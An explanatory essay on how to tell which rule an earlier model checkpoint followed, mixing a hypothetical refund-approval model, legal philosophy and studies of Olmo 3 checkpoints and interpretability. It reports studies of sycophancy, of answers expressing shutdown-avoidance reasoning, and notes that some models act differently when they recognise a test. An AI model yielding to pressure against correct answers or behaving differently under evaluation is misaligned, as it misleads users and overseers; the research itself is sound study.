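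One remedy is to let people give uncertain feedback, which later evidence can outweigh. They might label a picture as 90% likely to show a cat and 9% likely to show a dog, or state only how strongly their label should count as evidence.

Demski also wants the learner to be able to reinterpret past feedback. It might discover that a reviewer's labels are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes meant unusual and sometimes meant bad. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski adds that people have systematic biases, and that treating their labels as uncertain isn't enough to correct for them. For example, if all the shop's reviewers are too lenient with cheap requests, more labels from them won't reveal it.

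The learner's way of interpreting feedback could be wrong too. People can give feedback on that, but the learner then has to interpret the new feedback, and so on without end. Demski proposes that the system learn at every level of feedback and share what it learns between levels, because people can give feedback at only a few of them.

### When an approval becomes a slip

Suppose A's log had one more item, in which a reviewer rewarded the model for approving a $40 request without a receipt. Assume for now that the managers were equally likely to have intended the receipt rule or the amount rule from the start, and that reviewers apply the intended rule correctly 95% of the time. That reward is then 19 times as likely under the amount rule as under the receipt rule, so the probability that the managers intended the receipt rule falls to 5%.

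After the developers save A, reviewers judge three more requests of this kind and reward refusal each time. Each of these judgements is 19 times as likely under the receipt rule:

odds of receipt rule to amount rule = 1/19 × 19 × 19 × 19 = 361 to 1

The receipt rule now has a probability of about 99.7%. The first approval was a slip if and only if the managers intended that rule, so the probability that it was a slip has risen from 5% to about 99.7%. The later feedback has reversed the interpretation of an earlier label, as Demski wants, without changing the label in the log.

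The three later judgements give people a better estimate of whether the managers already wanted receipts when the reviewer approved the request. If they did, the reviewer made a mistake in approving it, and the later judgements let people find out.

But the calculation assumes that the managers already had a rule in mind. Suppose they may instead have had no view, and that each of the three possibilities has a probability of one third. Suppose also that, if they had no view, the reviewer was equally likely to approve or refuse, and the managers were equally likely to later settle on receipts or on amounts. After the same four judgements, the probability that the approval was a slip is only about 17%, and the probability that the managers did not yet have a rule is 83%.

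More corrections in favour of receipts would hardly change these figures. Managers who always wanted receipts and managers who settled on them later would make the same corrections, so the odds between these two possibilities stay at 1 to 5. Evidence from before the approval could distinguish them, such as an email in which a manager told reviewers to check for receipts.

Reclassifying the approval also does not change A. The reward had already shifted A's parameters slightly in favour of cheap requests without receipts, and the developers would have to train another model without that reward to remove its influence. So the mistaken approval may help explain what A does, even though it is poor evidence of what the managers wanted.

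In a review of Demski's essay approved by fellow reviewers Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy doubts that language has a single correct usage to learn, since journalism and fiction have different norms that often conflict. He also argues that learning what feedback really means only restates the problem of specifying what people want. A system that judges its own way of learning would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and two such systems might not reach the same conclusions. He accepts that a research agenda may raise problems it can't yet solve. Demski himself concluded that the design he sketched did not achieve reinterpretable feedback.

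The worry about initial assumptions already applies to the refund log, where the same four judgements gave a 99.7% probability of a slip under one set of assumptions and 17% under another. So even a learner that rereads all its feedback may need someone to tell it whether the managers could have been undecided.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long argued about how to judge conduct that an existing rule didn't clearly cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly bans cars, but it may not ban bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle such cases, so a judge has to choose, based on the rule's purpose. Suppose someone skates through the park, and a week later a judge rules that roller skates are vehicles. On Hart's view, the law hadn't settled whether skating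 was banned until the judge ruled. Ronald Dworkin thought that the principles behind the law usually favour one answer already, so the skater may have broken the rule before any judge said so.

Jackman compared speakers to judges. Judges have to decide the cases that come before them, so they must rule on the skater even though "vehicle" is vague. But a judge who settles what "vehicle" covers is applying a new answer to skating that happened before the ruling. That may justify the fine, but it doesn't show that the skater misread the sign at the gate.

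### Was the bank mistaken when it paid?

In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1998), the judges of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, disagreed about almost exactly this question. Between 1982 and 1985 the bank Kleinwort Benson made interest rate swaps with four local authorities. In a swap, one side pays interest at a fixed rate on a notional sum, and the other pays a market rate on the same sum. Overall, the bank paid the authorities £811,208. In 1991, in a different case, the House of Lords held that local authorities had no power to make such agreements, which were therefore void.

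The bank recovered the £388,114 it had paid in the six years before it sued. It could recover the other £423,094 only if it had paid by mistake, because the six-year limit would then run from when it discovered the mistake or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. But when the bank paid, everyone involved believed the contracts were valid.

Since 1802, English courts had generally refused to order the return of money paid under a mistake about the law. The judges abolished that rule, and a majority of three to two also held that people could recover money they had paid on a settled understanding of the law that a court later rejected. In the majority's view, the 1991 decision applied to the past as well, so the bank had been mistaken each time it thought it owed the money.

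The bank's barrister, Richard Southwell, argued that the 1991 decision had revealed a mistake that banks and authorities had made in applying a 1972 Act, and hadn't changed the law. He also objected that a defence based on settled opinion would reward bad legal advice. A client could prove a mistake and recover the money if their lawyer had got the accepted view wrong, but not if the lawyer had reported it correctly.

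Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who dissented, agreed that the 1991 decision applied to earlier events, but argued that "retrospection cannot falsify history". He imagined someone who makes a payment in 1990 because of a 1930 Court of Appeal decision, which the House of Lords overrules in 1997. In 1990 the payer correctly believed that the 1930 decision was the law. A later ruling can change what he owed, but it can't change what he believed or make that belief false at the time.

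The disagreement also did not depend on the old theory that judges only discover the law and never make it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson called that theory a fairy tale, borrowing the phrase from an earlier judge, and Lord Goff, in the majority, accepted that judges develop the law.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson also explained why his view still allowed later rulings to have other effects on the past. In another case, a prison governor had calculated a woman's release date by a method the courts approved at the time. A court later adopted a different method, which meant the prison had held her 59 days too long, and the Court of Appeal allowed her claim for false imprisonment. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said her case was about the correct length of her sentence, whereas the bank's was about what it had believed when it paid.

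His argument seems right about the imagined payer, who relied on a binding decision. It is less convincing about the actual bank, because no court had decided that local authorities could make swaps. The bank's belief was about what the 1972 Act allowed, and such a belief can be false even if every lawyer shares it. The bank's payments resemble the refused request with an emailed receipt, where the question was whether the existing wording already covered the case. Lord Browne-Wilkinson would still have protected payments that all skilled lawyers would have thought were due. He argued that it would be unfair to make people repay money decades later because a court had changed its mind.

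In 2020 the UK Supreme Court reconsidered the decision's effect on time limits. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW, the court decided by four to three that the extended time limit applies to mistakes of law. It also held that time starts to run when the claimant could, with reasonable diligence, have recognised that he had a worthwhile claim.

The shop doesn't need to decide whether to call what A did in May a "mistake". It can give the customer with the $250 request a refund because its policy now entitles her to one, and still accept that A broke no policy at the time.

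### Revising the document a model should follow

AI developers also write general principles for their models, and they revise these more often than most countries revise their statutes. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that such principles can't determine their own application. On this view, what a general principle requires becomes definite only in relation to a particular case, and someone has to judge which facts matter and which principle should give way.

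Razeghi relies on work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted the comparisons between answers that developers use in training. In some comparisons, all the relevant principles favour the same answer. In others, two principles favour different answers (conflict), or no principle clearly favours either (indifference). Conflict and indifference were more common than one might expect. In those cases the annotator, who may be a person or a model, has to choose an answer, and the resulting label records the choice but not the reason for it.

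If the principles agreed on one answer and the annotator chose the other, a reviewer can call that choice a mistake by the standard of the time. Buyl and colleagues also found cases like this. If the principles conflicted, the annotator used discretion, and a developer who later ranks the principles is adding a rule that was missing at the time. Without a record of the annotator's reasons, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the annotator overlooked a principle or deliberately set it aside. Razeghi compares annotators to judges, whose discretion is acceptable only if they give reasons that others can review, and he recommends that developers log why one principle prevailed over another.

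Revising a rule, rather than just clarifying it, can change whether an output counts as a mistake. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI instructed models not to produce content unsuitable for a professional conversation, and gave extreme gore as an example. In the February 2025 version, it kept a general ban on extreme gore but made exceptions for contexts such as history, news and creative writing.

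Suppose a novelist asked for a gory scene in a wartime field hospital in June 2024, and the model wrote it. The answer broke the version of the rule then in force, but it is probably acceptable under the later version. A refusal would have complied with the earlier version but would look overcautious under the later one.

The exception looks more like a change than a clarification, because the earlier rule had no exception for fiction. To argue that OpenAI never meant to rule out war novels and only made this explicit in 2025, someone would need evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2024, for the same reason that the shop needed an email from before the reviewer's approval. The later version still takes judgement to apply, as Razeghi would expect. Two careful reviewers could agree that the scene is creative writing but disagree about whether it needed so much blood.

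### Where judging by the new standard helps

Developers have good reasons to judge old outputs by new standards. The shop can use its June policy to find customers who should now get refunds, and to relabel A's old decisions and train the next model on the new labels. It can do both without claiming anything about what A was tracking in May, or even about what the managers wanted then.

The new standard misleads people when they use it to explain what the model did. Suppose that in May A refused all 25 requests over $100 that came with a receipt. An auditor who applies the May policy finds no errors among them, because the policy didn't cover them, while one who applies the June policy finds 25. If the second auditor concludes that A was trying to follow the receipt rule and kept failing, she may look for a fault in how A reads receipts. But A may read receipts correctly and decide by the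 amount.

The same confusion can spoil a comparison between models. If a later model approves all such requests and the auditor judges both models by the June policy, she will find that errors fell from 25 to none. The later model does better by the shop's current standard, but this isn't evidence that it is better at applying the policy it was trained on. To compare how well each model followed its own instructions, the auditor has to record which version of the policy was in force when each model was trained and judge each model by that version.

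## What does running the earlier version again show?

Kripke's sceptic lets Jones consult every fact about his past, but nobody can give the Jones of last year a new sum. He has changed since then, so his answer today is evidence about him as he is now. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so developers can load A and give it a request nobody had thought of when they saved it. If the managers first wonder in June about emailed receipts, the developers can still find out how A would have handled them in May.

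Later corrections can't change A's answers, but they can bring up a kind of case that everyone had overlooked, and the developers can now try it on A.

### Is a rule just a set of dispositions?

Testing A like this assumes that its rule depends on what it is disposed to do. Philosophers have tried to answer Kripke with the same idea. In its simplest form, the idea is that Jones meant addition by "plus" because he was disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three objections to this.

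Jones's dispositions are finite. He has no disposition to add numbers so large that he would die before he could take them in. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for such numbers, and Jones's dispositions then fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that even a glass has unlimited dispositions. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there, and in the same sense Jones would give the sum for enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't say that Jones has the potential to be world champion.

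People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only what people do under normal conditions, when they are clear-headed, and to require that the proportion of sums they get wrong shrink towards zero as they do more sums. The objection in the encyclopedia is that someone who meant a quus-like function, but kept getting it wrong, could give the same answers as a reliable adder. To exclude her, Warren would have to include in his normal conditions that people mean addition, which is what he set out to explain.

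The remaining objection is that dispositions concern what Jones *will* say, whereas meaning is supposed to settle what he *should* say.

That objection doesn't apply to a tracked rule, which only has to explain A's outputs. The objection from error is much weaker for the same reason. Addition without carrying explains Smith's answers better than addition does, because it predicts the 28, and her teacher can still mark the sum wrong. Occasional errors are harder, because if Smith forgets to carry one time in ten, her lapses might be part of her rule or might interfere with it. It would help to know whether anything about the sums predicts her lapses.

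A's finitude also matters less. A can read requests only up to a certain length, so the number of different requests it can read is vast but finite, and it is disposed to respond to each in some way. Two rules that differ only for longer requests explain equally well everything A can do.

Nobody can run A on every request it could read, so the developers have to generalize from the ones they try, and they will prefer a rule that treats similar requests alike. The philosopher David Lewis thought a preference of this kind could answer Kripke's sceptic. Quus changes at an arbitrary boundary, so on his view it is less natural than plus, and people are less likely to mean it. Kripke's objection to appeals to simplicity doesn't apply here, because a guess about how A would treat an untried request can be right or wrong, and the developers can check it by running the request.

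### Two hundred requests

Suppose the developers write 100 requests over $100 with a receipt and 100 requests under $100 without one, varying the items and the wording. They run A once on each request. The table shows how many of the 200 decisions each candidate rule correctly predicts under two possible results.

| Rule | Prediction for receipt, over $100 | Prediction for no receipt, under $100 | Right if A approves 92 and 11 | Right if A approves 52 and 49 |
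|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt rule | approve | refuse | 181 | 103 |
| Amount rule | refuse | approve | 19 | 97 |
| Either rule | approve | approve | 103 | 101 |
| Both rule | refuse | refuse | 97 | 99 |

If A approves 92 of the expensive requests and 11 of the cheap ones, the receipt rule is clearly the best of the four. Another 200 requests would give slightly different counts, so the developers should also work out how far A's underlying approval rates might be from 92% and 11%. One common method is the Wilson interval, which Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used for their own tests of checkpoints. For a proportion p in n trials, the interval runs between the two values of

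(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 85% to 96% for the expensive requests and 6% to 19% for the cheap ones. The intervals are far apart, so chance is a very poor explanation of the difference. But they only cover requests like the ones the developers wrote, which may not resemble what customers send.

The receipt rule still gets 19 decisions wrong. These could be irregular lapses, or they could follow a pattern. If all eight requests that A refused despite a receipt were for more than $2,000, "approve with a receipt, up to $2,000" would describe A's rule better. The developers would then have to test that description on fresh requests, because a search through enough features will turn up one that fits eight refusals by chance.

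If A approves 52 and 49, none of the four rules does noticeably better than chance. The intervals are 42% to 62% and 39% to 59%. A may still use receipts and prices but give them equal weight, so that it approves when both count in favour, refuses when both count against, and has no settled tendency when they conflict. Or it may decide these requests by something else, such as whether they are for shoes or a television.

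Repeated runs can separate these explanations if A samples its answers at random according to their probabilities. The developers could run each request 20 times. If A has no settled tendency, most requests will get around 10 approvals. If A goes by the item, requests for shoes might get close to 20 approvals and requests for televisions close to none. A request with an even chance of approval would get the same decision in all 20 runs only about once in 524,000 sets of 20.

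The first result would mean that it is indeterminate which of the four rules A tracked. The second would show that A tracked a rule nobody had listed.

### A feature nobody listed

Suppose A approved 92 and 11, and someone then notices that in both the feedback and the test, every request with a receipt also had an order number, and no request without a receipt had one. An order-number rule now fits the 200 decisions exactly as well as the receipt rule, so it is again unclear which rule A was following.

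To find out which rule A was following, the developers write 100 expensive requests with a receipt but no order number, and 100 with an order number but no receipt. If A approves 14 of the first set and 90 of the second, it was going by the order number. Langosco and colleagues had to do something similar to tell "go right" from "go to the wall" in CoinRun, where they made the end wall permeable.

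The discovery reopens the question for the developers but doesn't change A, which already had a disposition towards requests with an order number and no receipt. More testing can reduce this underdetermination. The trainers in the receipt history might never have found out, because their 25 corrections in favour of receipts could all have involved requests with order numbers.

Developers can avoid some surprises by deciding at random which features each request has. Each feature will then appear in about 100 of the 200 requests, and no two features will reliably go together. One test can therefore estimate the separate effects of perhaps ten features. It can't cover every combination of them or include a feature that nobody has thought of.

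### Olmo 3 at sixteen moments

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that Ettinger and colleagues trained to reason step by step. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers that express this kind of reasoning.

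Sixteen checkpoints answered the same 76 tasks, and another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows how many answers scored at least 0.5 at each of seven of those checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Flagged answers out of 76 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training by imitation | 19 | 25.00% | 15.79–35.53% |
| After training on preference pairs | 29 | 38.16% | 27.63–48.68% |
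| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.05% | 34.21–57.89% |
| Step 450 | 27 | 35.53% | 25.00–46.05% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.37% | 13.16–31.58% |
| Step 1375 | 13 | 17.11% | 9.21–25.00% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.84% | 5.26–19.74% |

Each answer accounts for about 1.3 percentage points, so small movements mean little. The number of flagged answers rose from a baseline of 19 to a peak of 35, and ten of the sixteen extra answers had appeared before reinforcement learning began. The count was 26 at step 175 and 29 at step 275, so the exact position of the peak is doubtful. Its height is also doubtful, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at step 200, not much better than chance for a yes/no label. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers.

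The fall below the baseline is better supported. Alparslan and colleagues give p-values of 0.015 in their abstract and 0.009 in the main text for the same comparison, and either would usually count as significant. They also found a fall in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 27 flagged answers to 17, though they tested only the start and end of that sequence. But they cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. If later checkpoints wrote longer reasoning, some of their answers may have been cut off before they reached anything a judge would flag.

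Someone who had only the final model would misjudge the earlier checkpoints. The checkpoint after imitation gave flagged answers on 19 tasks, while the final model did so on only 6 of those and on 3 others. Even a flagged answer from the earlier checkpoint shows only that it wrote the flagged reasoning when given that task, not that it had a goal of avoiding shutdown.

An earlier version can behave better than a later one. Latif and colleagues gave harmful requests to twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints. On the AILuminate set, the base model gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time. Among the checkpoints trained for conversation, the rate fell to 4.8% after imitation training, then rose to 9.8% in the final model.

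### Which questions sway a model

A model's total can also stay much the same while its behaviour on individual questions changes completely. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user, for example by dropping an answer when the user objects without giving a reason.

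Huang and Cai's main test used 240 short moral accounts, including one by someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured the effect of pressure on each item as the chance that the model changed its verdict after a disagreement minus the chance that it did so after a neutral remark.

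The average of these effects shows how much a checkpoint yields overall, and the full list of 240, which Huang and Cai call an item map, shows which items it yields on. They put the map on a log-odds scale so that an item doesn't look insensitive merely because the model would probably have changed its verdict anyway.

To compare an earlier checkpoint with the final model, they also had to allow for items on which both change their verdict without any pressure. They first predicted the final model's map from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. Then they added the earlier checkpoint's own map and measured how much the prediction improved on items they had held back:

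I = 1 − (error using unpressured answers and map) / (error using unpressured answers alone)

The error is the sum of squared differences between prediction and result. If adding the map reduces it from 100 to 15, I is 0.85. A value of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means the map does not reduce the error.

Disagreement already made the base version of Olmo 3 7B 54 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. Yet no pretraining checkpoint in that line of training scored above 0.15 for predicting where the final model would yield, and the median score for base models across 29 lines was 0.03. The final pattern formed after pretraining. On a version of the measure that covers all 13 forms of pressure tested, the Olmo 3 checkpoints after imitation training scored 0.53 in the conversation line and 0.89 in the reasoning line. After training on preference pairs, both scored above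 0.9.

Hermes-3 and Meta's own Instruct model, which both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base, illustrate the difference. On the peanut story, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. These two models are rather like a branching pair, although nobody set out to correct them in opposite directions. Someone who inferred the base model's weak points from Hermes-3 would describe the same file differently from someone who inferred them from Meta's model.

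So a final model's behaviour is a poor guide to how its distant predecessors behaved. Huang and Cai predicted later models' behaviour from that of earlier ones, but a relation this weak would probably help little in the other direction too. A checkpoint from an adjacent stage is much more useful. For Tülu 3 70B, they used the checkpoint from the preceding stage to predict the 20% of items on which the final model would yield most, and 90% of the predicted items were correct. Predictions from a model trained from the same base by another route were 50% correct, and random guesses would have been 20% correct.

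The exceptions were five models that went straight from the Olmo 3 base to reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage. For these, the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94. When Huang and Cai used the models' chat format instead of plain speaker labels, the range was 0.05 to 0.76. How much a model keeps from its predecessors therefore seems to depend on the training in between and on how the researchers format the prompt.

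### When the test changes the answer

Even simple totals depend on the test. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), three published tests of sycophancy gave different results for the same Olmo 3 7B checkpoints.

| What the test counts as sycophancy | Base | After imitation | After preference pairs | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
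| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The base model was the most sycophantic of the four on the pushback test and the least sycophantic on the other tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is present before training on preference pairs. But Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced the rise of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B Instruct to training on preference pairs.

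Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement. How often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user influences it and on how firmly it held the answer to begin with. They measure firmness by a gap:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is how much the user's suggestion reduces this gap. Suppose one model assigns its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested one 0.1, a gap of 2.08, while another assigns them 0.5 and 0.4, a gap of 0.22. A push of 1 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, even though the user influenced both equally. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore make it look less sycophantic without changing the user's influence on it.

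Yao and colleagues also found two separate habits in the 13 checkpoints they tested. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor rather than an unreliable source. But when the user objected to an answer the model had already given, base models mostly kept it, while every later checkpoint dropped its answers more often than its base did. This doesn't fit easily with Huang and Cai's finding that models in most lines of training already gave way in conversation before the later stages. The two teams tested different sets of models, and Huang and Cai wrote the first answers themselves, whereas Yao and colleagues tested each model on its own answers.

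A model with the same parameters can behave differently under different settings. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B gave unsafe answers to 31.7% of harmful requests with its reasoning mode off and to 40.8% with it on. Each figure describes the model only in that setting. To find out how A treated customers in May, the developers should run it with the instructions and settings it had then.

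The way a program chooses A's answers can also mislead. Some tests, including that of Alparslan and colleagues, always take the most probable next token. A model with a 51% chance of approving a request would approve it every time, which would make a slight tendency look like a firm rule. Sampling reveals the tendency but takes many runs. Huang and Cai usually drew 21 answers for each condition.

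Base models are also harder to test because many of them can't follow the instructions. In the pushback test, Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers, often ones where the base model had started inventing questions, so the base model's 78.4% covers only the remaining answers. Huang and Cai screened checkpoints by testing whether they could tell clear wrongdoing from acceptable behaviour in 102 stories. Early Olmo 3 checkpoints failed this screen in the chat format, so their low scores for yielding in that format don't show that they resisted pressure.

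Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a rerun may not show what a checkpoint did for real users.

The developers can catch some of these problems by mixing familiar requests into the test. The trainers rewarded A 600 times for approving cheap requests with a receipt. If A now approves only 60 of 100 such requests, something about the test is probably wrong, and the developers shouldn't trust A's answers to the $250 requests.

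## Can the earlier model's internal workings settle the matter?

Tests on checkpoint A can fail to distinguish between two rules, as they did when every request with a receipt also had an order number. The developers told those rules apart with new requests, but they could also examine A's internal workings. Anyone who runs A can record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns a request into an answer. These might show which feature A uses, even if nobody has thought to test for it.

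### What it takes to find a rule in a network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theory of how to match a procedure to a network, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. To avoid this, someone who thinks A carries out the amount rule should start with a definite procedure: read the price, check whether it is under $100, and approve if it is. They then need to map each step to A's activations. For example, they might propose that a certain pattern in a middle layer means "under $100".

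The developers can test the mapping by intervening on the network. Suppose A refuses a $250 request. The developers run A on a $40 request, copy the pattern that supposedly means "under $100", and paste it into the run on the $250 request, changing nothing else. If A applies the amount rule in the proposed way, it should now approve the $250 request. If it goes by the order number, the swap should make no difference. Researchers repeat such swaps many times and measure the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network gives the answer that the procedure predicts.

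### Adding on a circle

One of the best-understood examples is a small one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This is ordinary addition, except that 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

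The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 training steps, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number n on a circle, at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the positions of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

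cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

This gives the position of the sum. The angle returns to its starting point at 113, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. With only one value, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total ends up well below the right answer's.

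Several kinds of evidence support this description. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons respond mainly to one of the five frequencies. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse. Deleting everything else reduced the loss, a measure of how little probability the network gives to the right answers, by 70%, so the network did slightly better without the parts that the description leaves out.

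### Halfway through training

Once they knew the procedure, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it is low if the general procedure works well by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it is high if the network relies on the general procedure even for pairs it could have memorised.

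| Phase | Training steps | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a procedure. The clean-up comes from weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training. Memorising the pairs requires larger parameters than the general procedure does, so once the general procedure works, weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers.

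At step 8,000, the network answers the training pairs correctly and does badly on the others. Addition modulo 113 doesn't explain the wrong answers. A memorised list explains both results, but not why deleting five frequencies harms the network's answers to the training pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes the general algorithm before the clean-up as heavily hampered by "noise" from the memorised one. Part of the network is computing sums, but the network as a whole is not yet tracking addition.

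The network added almost perfectly by step 14,000, but that doesn't show it was following addition at step 8,000. The same reasoning would imply that it was following addition at step 1,000, when it was not using the five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. Their result concerns whole training runs, but suppose that switching weight decay off at step 8,000 would also have prevented the clean-up. The checkpoint would then have two possible futures, as A does, and its restricted and excluded losses at step 8,000 would be the same in both.

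These measures did depend on hindsight in one respect, because the researchers learned from the finished network which five frequencies to look for. That determined what they measured in the earlier versions, but not the result. However, a measure built from those five would miss any other frequencies that an earlier version relied on for a while before they disappeared. There may have been such frequencies, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how frequencies emerge from random starting parameters by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some probably lose out.

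Checkpoint A would be much harder to study. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that they can add in another way. They called this other procedure the "pizza". They called the one that Nanda and colleagues had found the "clock", because it adds angles much as one adds hours.

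The pizza procedure also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2, and both pairs add up to 4 o'clock. The pair 7 and 9 also adds up to 4 o'clock, but its midpoint lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. All three midpoints are therefore on one line through the centre, and each possible sum has its own line. A network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in.

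This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre itself, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The scores for the two procedures show the difference:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. A network using the pizza procedure should therefore be less confident about such pairs, while the confidence of a network using the clock should not depend on how far apart the numbers are.

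Zhong and colleagues tested this on a standard transformer and on one whose attention they held constant. Holding attention constant removed the transformer's means of multiplying one input by another, which the clock requires. They then tested each network with only some of its circles. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The standard network got 100% right with three, and its accuracy didn't depend on the distance. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle.

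The clock formula accounted for about 75% of the same variation. Someone who had read only the earlier work could have found circles in this network, seen a fairly good fit and reported that the network used a clock. The clock formula's wrong predictions about distance showed that it did not.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition.

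Both networks add correctly, so in one sense they follow the same rule, just as two clerks do if both require a receipt and a price under $100 but check them in a different order. If the question about A is which requests it would approve, this kind of difference doesn't matter. It matters when the procedures give different answers. For example, an early checkpoint with only one working circle would make different mistakes depending on which procedure it was learning.

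### Too many explanations

Zhong and colleagues could tell their two procedures apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests always leave a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is yes and that they are not both yes. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accept either.

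The network was so small that the researchers could try every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also took two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that matched the steps of each. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap test, including some for each procedure.

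The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

All these explanations agree that the network computes XOR and disagree only about how, so they don't show that the rule it tracks is indeterminate. They are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to find A's rule by examining its circuits instead of testing it on new requests. Two circuits that agree on every request so far might give different answers to the next one, and a circuit that works on its own may not be the one A relies on.

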